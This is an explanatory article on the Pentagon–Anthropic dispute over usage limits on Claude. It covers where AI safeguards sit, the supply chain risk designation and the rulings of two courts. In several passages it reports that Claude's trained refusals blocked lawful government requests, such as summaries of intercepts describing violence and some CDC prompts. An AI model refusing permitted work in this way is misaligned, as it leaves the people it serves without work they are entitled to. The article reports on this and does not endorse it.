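# Military AI: the military's demand for latitude and developers' safeguards

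## What do militaries and AI developers disagree about?

Armed forces have for years used artificial intelligence in software made for one job, such as finding vehicles in drone footage. A general AI model can do many jobs, such as summarising a report, writing code or drafting a plan. These models are large language models, and their developers are private companies that train them on enormous quantities of text and sell them to schools, banks and governments. The developers also limit what customers may do with the models, and these limits are called safeguards, or guardrails. Militaries and developers disagree about who has final authority over these limits when the customer is a military.

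The dispute became public in the United States, between the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude. It grew out of agreements that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced on 14 July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million on "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The announcement did not mention limits on use. Within eight months the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over those limits, and their litigation was still running in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

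### From the developer to the operator

An AI model usually passes through other companies before it reaches military staff. The developer trains the model, producing a very large file of numbers, called weights, that normally needs a data centre to run. A cloud provider supplies the data centre. An integrator builds the program that military staff use and connects the model to their maps, databases and message traffic. Claude's integrator was Palantir, a data analytics company, as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Claude was also the first such model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. The operator who uses the program may be an intelligence analyst, a supply clerk or a planner on a general's staff.

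Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for the Top Secret clearance that lets it support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The court found that Anthropic's role ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, the company cannot read the prompts that users type, change the model or switch it off.

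Some routes look simpler to the user. GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives staff a choice of chatbots for everyday work. CDAO listed several other routes in 2025, including an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage, and the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and manage targets.

### Four places for a limit

Suppose an analyst asks a model for a one-page summary of forty intercepted messages between members of a foreign militia. This is very routine intelligence work, but a safeguard could still block the request at any of four places, which differ a good deal in who can change them and how quickly.

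A developer can limit military use through its usage policy, a written list of what customers may and may not do with its model. The policy binds the military only through a contract, which is sometimes with the integrator. As of January 2026, the policy that Anthropic had agreed with the Pentagon's platform partners allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the analyst's summary was within the rules. The summary would have broken the rules if the messages had come from mass surveillance of Americans, but the software would still have produced it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Both sides must agree to change such a term, which can take an afternoon or never happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for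 research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 without reaching an agreement.

A developer can also build limits into the model itself by rewarding some answers and discouraging others during training until the model tends to decline certain requests, a tendency called a trained refusal. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as examples of tasks that Anthropic has disabled. The court also described broader training in principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Broad principles are more likely than a short list of disabled tasks to cause mistaken refusals. A model that has learned to avoid violent material may decline to summarise forty messages about an ambush,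 although the analyst only wants to know what the militia is planning. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the ruling, the appellate record includes similar refusals of government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

Anthropic trains separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. Anthropic says these models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. Only the developer can make such a change, unless it has released the model's weights, in which case a customer can retrain the model. Because a deployed Claude model is static, Anthropic can't make the change with a quick patch. It has to train a replacement, which then has to pass the cloud providers' and the Pentagon's tests.

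A developer may run classifiers, which are programs separate from the model that read requests or answers and flag or block prohibited ones. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that work in real time and can sometimes intervene. A bomb recipe in one of the intercepted messages might set off a classifier even if the model would have answered. Whoever runs the classifier can adjust it or turn it off without retraining anything, so it is the quickest technical safeguard to change. On a closed network, that person is likely to work for the customer or a contractor. Claude Gov's only safeguard of this kind is a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything, so the analyst would still get her summary even if a high score was logged.

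The remaining place for a limit is the machine on which the model runs. A developer that insists on cloud-only deployment keeps its model in data centres and off drones, missiles and vehicles, where it would have to work without a link to anyone (edge deployment). The analyst meets a more ordinary limit of this kind, set by the government itself. GenAI.mil is approved for sensitive but unclassified material, so she may not paste classified intercepts into it, whatever the contract and the model allow. Moving a model somewhere new is slow because it requires a copy from the developer, suitable hardware and another round of security approval. But once the copy is on the customer's network, the developer cannot withdraw it.

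Public argument about the dispute often fails to distinguish between these safeguards. The D.C. Circuit stated that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested, while the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy. Both can be right, because a trained refusal stops a request and a contract clause does not. This reading fits a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model and not Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to open the model to the agency's work. Removing Anthropic's restrictions from the contract would therefore not by itself have made Claude more willing to summarise a violent message, and retraining Claude would not have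 given the Pentagon the contractual freedom it was asking for.

### From office work to weapons

Most military users of these models are doing paperwork. By the end of August 2026, GenAI.mil had attracted more than 1.7 million users in a department of just over three million people, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). In its first months, users praised it for memos, slides and award packages, and some doubted that it could do much more, as BGR reported in *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The purposes the Pentagon lists are also mostly office work, and include planning, policy, logistics, administration and market research for equipment buyers, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

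Planning can come close to command. Nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps took six weeks to write a complete operations order for an exercise using GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Congress that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The Pentagon's comparison covers speed, not the quality of the order. Users have also built more than 100,000 custom agents on the platform, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants to extend it to higher classification levels, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*.

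The number of users is a poor measure of decision support, in which a model sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans and a human then decides. Military Times reported that Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat; the department is developing combat uses separately, on classified networks. In early 2026, Claude was still the only one of the four companies' models on those networks, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, and the military had used it in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Fox News reported that during the conflict with Iran, the military confirmed it was using advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions. Court filings in June showed that a government version of xAI's Grok had been running inside Maven during that war. Stanley put the scale at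 more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

That is about one target every three minutes, day and night. With many officers deciding in parallel, this pace doesn't necessarily mean that anyone rushed. But it makes the human part of the decision harder to judge from outside, and that part is all that separates decision support from a fully autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A standing Pentagon directive governs such weapons. The D.C. Circuit described a possible use of Claude in which the model would identify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike.

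Most people in the military who currently use AI use it for office work, but its use in decision support is more consequential because far more depends on a single answer.

### The two positions

The Pentagon holds that it must be free to put a model it has bought to any lawful use, and that no supplier may veto its operations. A defence official told CBS News that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

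Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but it will not permit its models to be used on any terms for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It considers today's models too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, and it argues that existing law does not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. After Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security, Anthropic wrote that no "intimidation or punishment" from the Pentagon would change its position.

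Not all developers share Anthropic's position. Axios reported that by early 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work. A senior administration official claimed that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work.

The dispute is also narrower than either side's language suggests. The Pentagon does not ask for a right to break the law, and a senior official there told CBS News that the quarrel had nothing to do with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks. The two sides still disagree about uses that are lawful, or arguably lawful, but that the developer thinks its model should not serve, and about who decides whether a given case is one of them. The official who spoke to Axios saw considerable grey area around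 both red lines and called it unworkable to negotiate case by case. The analyst's forty messages are an easy case, but a harder one would be forty million messages, some of them to or from people in the United States. The Pentagon would then look to the law, while Anthropic would want its own limit to apply as well.

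## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree?

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. It told Anthropic to first remove every usage restriction and make the model available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Claude Gov had run under restrictions since March 2025, and the Pentagon had not recorded them as a security problem. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for classified work while those restrictions were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin heard one of the two cases that followed.

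### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei proposed guardrails and wrote that they came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it did not want Claude on those terms.

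The policy already let Pentagon users run offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. Accounts differ on whether they could also use Claude to develop weapons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account of the appeals court's ruling, lists weapons development among the permitted uses, while Emil Michael said in November that Anthropic did not allow it. Lin's findings do not settle the point, because her list of permitted activities omits weapons development but gives only examples. She found that the two bans had always been in the policy, but other bans could have been added and removed. The two accounts could both be right if an earlier policy banned weapons development and Anthropic dropped that ban during the talks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic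 later told the appeals court that in its final offer it had agreed to drop everything except the two bans. Under those terms, an engineer could have used Claude to help design a missile, but nobody could have let Claude choose and attack the missile's targets by itself.

Michael objected particularly to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. By his account, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. On paper, the offer was more generous than a flat ban, which would have allowed no exceptions. But to a commander with minutes to decide, having to call a supplier for permission would look much like giving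 it a veto.

### Venezuela and the ultimatum

A remark by someone at Anthropic worsened the dispute after the military used Claude in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Michael said in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to RedState, Anthropic put press reports into the record that identified the operation as the Maduro raid.

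Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not cite anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and before the ban Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael wrote that the existing contract "clearly permitted" it, so the executive's remark is at most evidence of an attitude. Defence officials nevertheless began to ask whether they could depend on Claude during an operation.

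Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

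If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later treated the second threat as proof that the first was insincere. The two threats do not strictly contradict each other, because a customer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But if the Pentagon had feared sabotage, it would have had little reason to force more of the company's product into its own systems.

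Amodei refused on 26 February in a public statement, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The ban and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He posted the order on Truth Social, his social media platform. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

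Civilian agencies acted the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

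The formal justification came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk that Anthropic posed, and the next day Hegseth signed designations under two separate laws. Anthropic received notice of both on 4 March. That same morning, Michael had sent Amodei new contract language and written, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive Hegseth's full determination under one of the laws until 19 March. It had already sued by then.

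The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell in early September, the month in which the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

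### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to orders under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in Lin's court, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words.

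| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology across the federal government |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
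| Ruling on Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

The courts had already disagreed in the spring. Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Anthropic was therefore excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still sell to other agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

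### Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. No trial was needed because she found no dispute over the facts that mattered. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. She held that a company openly insisting on a contract term, however stubbornly, is not committing that kind of act.

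By then the government had changed its account of the danger. In March Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off mid-operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. Anthropic called this a designation "in search of a justification" in a filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Lin observed that many software suppliers could tamper with an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, and its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

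The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but his six identical letters did not discuss this. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

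Lin's finding of retaliation applies more broadly than the statute, because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without it. The government said it would have, but Lin was not persuaded, because the usage restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone raising a supply chain risk, and the idea first came up after the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also pointed to April, when White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which would be odd if the government suspected the company of sabotage.

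Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice and no chance to answer before it acted. But she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. It agreed with Lin that courts may review such decisions, but its senior fellow Joel Thayer objected that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to ban Claude at the personnel office.

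### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided the other case mostly on the meaning of "manipulate". They gave the word its plain dictionary meaning, "arrange, operate, or control", which doesn't imply a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas called this a "certainty", not merely a risk, and added that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as RedState reported. The judges accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive under section 3252, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" do not.

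To explain why the training was a danger to national security, the majority cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and the uncertainty that the overseas operation had left about whether Claude would perform as expected. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

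This reasoning applies more to the next model than to the current one, on which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. At the hearing in May, Katsas said it hardly mattered which version the judges considered, because AI in three months would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He has a point, since a military that relies on a model in practice relies on a series of them, and the developer trains each one. But his argument leaves out that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it. How reassuring that is depends on how well the tests would catch a refusal that appears only in rare situations.

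The majority also agreed with Hegseth that no milder measure would do. It accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review. It doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, noting that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. On due process, the judges held that a chance to respond after the designation was enough, given the urgency. They pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic got that chance, but *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected its request for reconsideration in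 early June.

The two courts disagree about speech, and the difference between the statutes doesn't explain why. The majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. It held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public statements about AI safety. Lin also noticed that the Pentagon had kept negotiating, but she concluded that officials were bargaining in private while making an example of the company in public. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Amodei rejected the term and criticised it in the same statement. Michael's memo offers some support for both readings, since he listed the contract terms first among the reasons the risk had grown, and then the company's conduct in the press. The breadth of the February orders makes Lin's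 reading somewhat more convincing, at least for those orders, because a failed negotiation over military software does not require every civilian agency to delete Claude.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list and takes its meaning from the words before it. Sabotage is hostile by definition, and the statute refers to "maliciously" introducing an unwanted function. On her reading, the phrase covers other subversive or deceptive acts that Congress did not think to name. If it covered every deliberate change to how a product works, the references to sabotage and malice would be almost entirely redundant.

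She also relied on the law's purpose. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not such a threat. At the May hearing, she had found no evidence of malice in Michael's memo and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

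She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor, in AI or any other field, that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even if the restriction is lawful and the contractor applies it in good faith. Such a company would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority could answer that "extract data", which is also in the list, need not be malicious either, and that Congress chose "any person" in 2018 when it could have used the narrower "adversary" from the older law. Both points are real difficulties for Henderson, but her reading gives every word in the list some effect, and the majority's does not. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind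 of threat.

### What the rulings mean for a supplier with limits

Under Lin's ruling, a supplier may insist on limits and say publicly why. It risks losing the contract, and the Pentagon can hire a competitor the next day, but the government may not punish the company for its criticism by cutting it off from civilian agencies or from other firms' private business.

After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that takes the same stand has far more to lose. A supplier that trains refusals into its model, whatever its reasons, gives the Pentagon a legal ground to exclude it, and the exclusion extends to other companies' work for the Pentagon. Setting limits only by contract may not be safer, because the majority treated Anthropic's contract terms as a sign of what it might train into a later model. The ruling's logic also applies to other developers, since any developer that trains its models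 to refuse some requests is "manipulating" them in the same sense. The law allows the secretary to act against such a supplier but doesn't require it, so a developer's position may depend largely on whether it is on good terms with the Pentagon.

Lawyers who advise contractors have been asking how broadly the ruling could apply. The National Law Review suggests that a company might qualify as a risk if it can suspend its software for non-payment or send out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Nobody has reported a designation on such grounds, and a court might not uphold one.

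The ruling is already awkward for companies that merely use Claude. The contract clause that implements the ban forbids using Claude "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that includes, for example, a company-wide accounting program with Claude built in. Some contractors may decide it is simpler to remove Anthropic's products altogether.

### Where the case stands

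On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and response, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), the company said American firms risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the decision stands.

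Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance for the full court to settle. That is hard to reconcile with the concern among contractors, although a court may well prefer to wait for a second case to test a new statute. Such requests usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has better odds than most, given the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, goes further and expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

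The California case has moved less. The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's 13 November account of the litigation mentions no appeal of her August ruling. For now, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its non-military dealings with defence contractors. The section 4713 designation remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for it.

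## Why do military users say they need latitude?

On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon adopted the terms it had demanded of Anthropic in autumn 2025 as its policy for every AI supplier. Hegseth set out the policy in a memo to senior commanders, issued as the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

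This demand concerns the written limits in a usage policy. Hegseth's only ban concerning how a model behaves was on "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, but no test of how often a model refuses lawful military work. A supplier could therefore sign the new clause and still deliver a model that often refuses such work.

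Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth told CDAO to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written in statute, and included testing and certification among the areas where he wanted blockers removed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that he never mentioned ethical use. He also left the existing policy on human control of weapons in place without explaining how it fits with "any lawful use", so commanders may interpret the policy differently.

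### Choosing the mission and depending on the tool

Pentagon officials often treat two demands as one. They want to choose which missions they use a model for, and they want to be sure that nobody outside the chain of command can interfere once a mission has begun. If a planning staff isn't allowed to use a model for air strikes, a contract can grant permission. But a contract is of little help if the model stops answering halfway through the plan. To guard against that, the staff needs a copy that the supplier can't access, thorough testing beforehand and preferably a second model. These measures would not entitle the staff to ignore the terms it had signed.

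In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), Emil Michael said Anthropic had implied that the Maduro raid might have broken its terms, and that the company might "pull that software at any time" or add a guardrail to stop an operation. Anthropic denied this and said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the company could not do either to a deployed model.

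The concern about future models remained after that finding. According to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a redesign of Claude that would block work the Pentagon considered "contractually authorized". If that fear was reasonable, even a signed "any lawful use" clause would not have resolved it.

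Some retired officers want the government to have more control over the technology. Marks (2026), a former head of the Army Intelligence Center, argues for AI that the country "can inspect, adapt, and control", including open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes. Dees (2026), in *A retired general’s warning*, argues that America cannot fight using technology it does not control. A military that holds the weights can keep using a model even if the developer objects, and can try to train out unwanted refusals, but it also becomes responsible for retraining and testing the model.

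Hegseth's 30-day rule works against this kind of security. A model is least likely to behave unexpectedly if the Pentagon has tested it for a long time and left it unchanged, but Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". The model's behaviour may change with each replacement, and a month leaves little time for testing.

### Emergencies

Michael's basic worry, CBS News reported, is that troops will get used to a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an urgent situation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' shock at how much they depended on Anthropic.

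Military users' standard example is an incoming missile. A defence official described an intercontinental missile to the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Michael told Pirate Wires about hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to act, and by August he was saying two minutes. In every version, Anthropic is said to have answered that the Pentagon could call the company. Anthropic called this account "patently false". According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), its spokesman said that every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defence. Michael says that 20 people in the room heard Anthropic's answer.

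Whoever is right about the phone call, the two sides did not finally split over missile defence. Michael himself says that Anthropic granted an exception for a laser that shoots down a drone swarm over a base where people are asleep, and was open to automation in Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield that would be partly in space.

The example also fits the safeguards poorly. The usage policy could not have stopped an officer from using Claude during those 90 seconds, and if Claude had been trained to refuse, a phone call to Anthropic could not have changed that.

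The argument is stronger when it concerns the design of the system, years before any launch. Golden Dome's software would have to tell warheads from decoys and pick a weapon faster than a person could. A sensible programme manager would not build it around a model whose terms forbid that use, or whose supplier decides exceptions case by case. This is a good reason to agree the terms in advance, but for this system a written exception for missile defence would do that as well as an "any lawful use" clause.

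Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called it "ludicrous" to suggest using any current language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon (post reprinted in Marcus, *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*). According to Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*, he thought Anthropic's red lines on such weapons and on mass surveillance were reasonable.

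Michael replies that autonomy should depend on the risk. He said the military was writing procedures for different levels of autonomy, according to SecurityWeek. That is sensible, since a mistaken shot at a decoy in space endangers far fewer people than a mistaken strike on a house, but it is an argument about future weapons. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Newsday (2026) reported. If that was accurate, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have restricted his operations.

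### Who decides on the use of force

The Pentagon's argument from legitimacy applies even when there is no emergency. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and officers answer to him and to the law, while Anthropic's managers are unelected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). AFPI, the think tank that backed the government in court, wants the terms of war left to "those most accountable to the American people". The state also answers for an unlawful strike, so a supplier that bears none of that responsibility has a weak claim to share in the decision.

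Amodei accepted most of this. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. A company that declines to sell its product for a certain use is not commanding troops. But his offer was of limited use in early 2026, when no other company's model was running on the classified networks. By refusing, a sole supplier can decide what the military does, at least for some months, even if it doesn't want that power. The legitimacy argument rests largely on this dependence, so it weakens as other suppliers arrive.

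Michael often compares AI models with aircraft, saying that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly a plane. But Boeing does tell customers how much a plane can carry, and a pilot who ignores that limit puts the crew at risk. Amodei defended the ban on autonomous weapons as this kind of warning, about what Claude could not yet do reliably.

His case on surveillance was only partly of this kind. He warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Legislators normally decide whether the law is adequate, so the Pentagon's objection is strongest here. But that objection supports leaving the decision to Congress, not to the defence secretary alone. Albergotti cites a complaint in Lawfare, a national security law publication, that a defence secretary and a chief executive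 were haggling over rules that Congress should set.

Many former military leaders also opposed Hegseth on grounds of legitimacy. Newsday reported that 22 former senior military officials, including past secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, filed a brief in Judge Lin's court accusing Hegseth of using his authority for "retribution" and of threatening the rule-of-law principles that had strengthened the military. In April, former service secretaries told the appeals court that the designation was an unprecedented and dangerous step for the military's civilian leadership, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

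These briefs challenge only the punishment, so an officer could fully agree with them and still want a model without usage limits. Shanahan goes further because he thinks the limits themselves are reasonable.

### Exceptions that nobody can list in advance

When Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found what he describes as 25 pages of restrictions in the Anthropic contract, including a ban on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He tried to negotiate exceptions one scenario at a time and gave up. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he told Pirate Wires.

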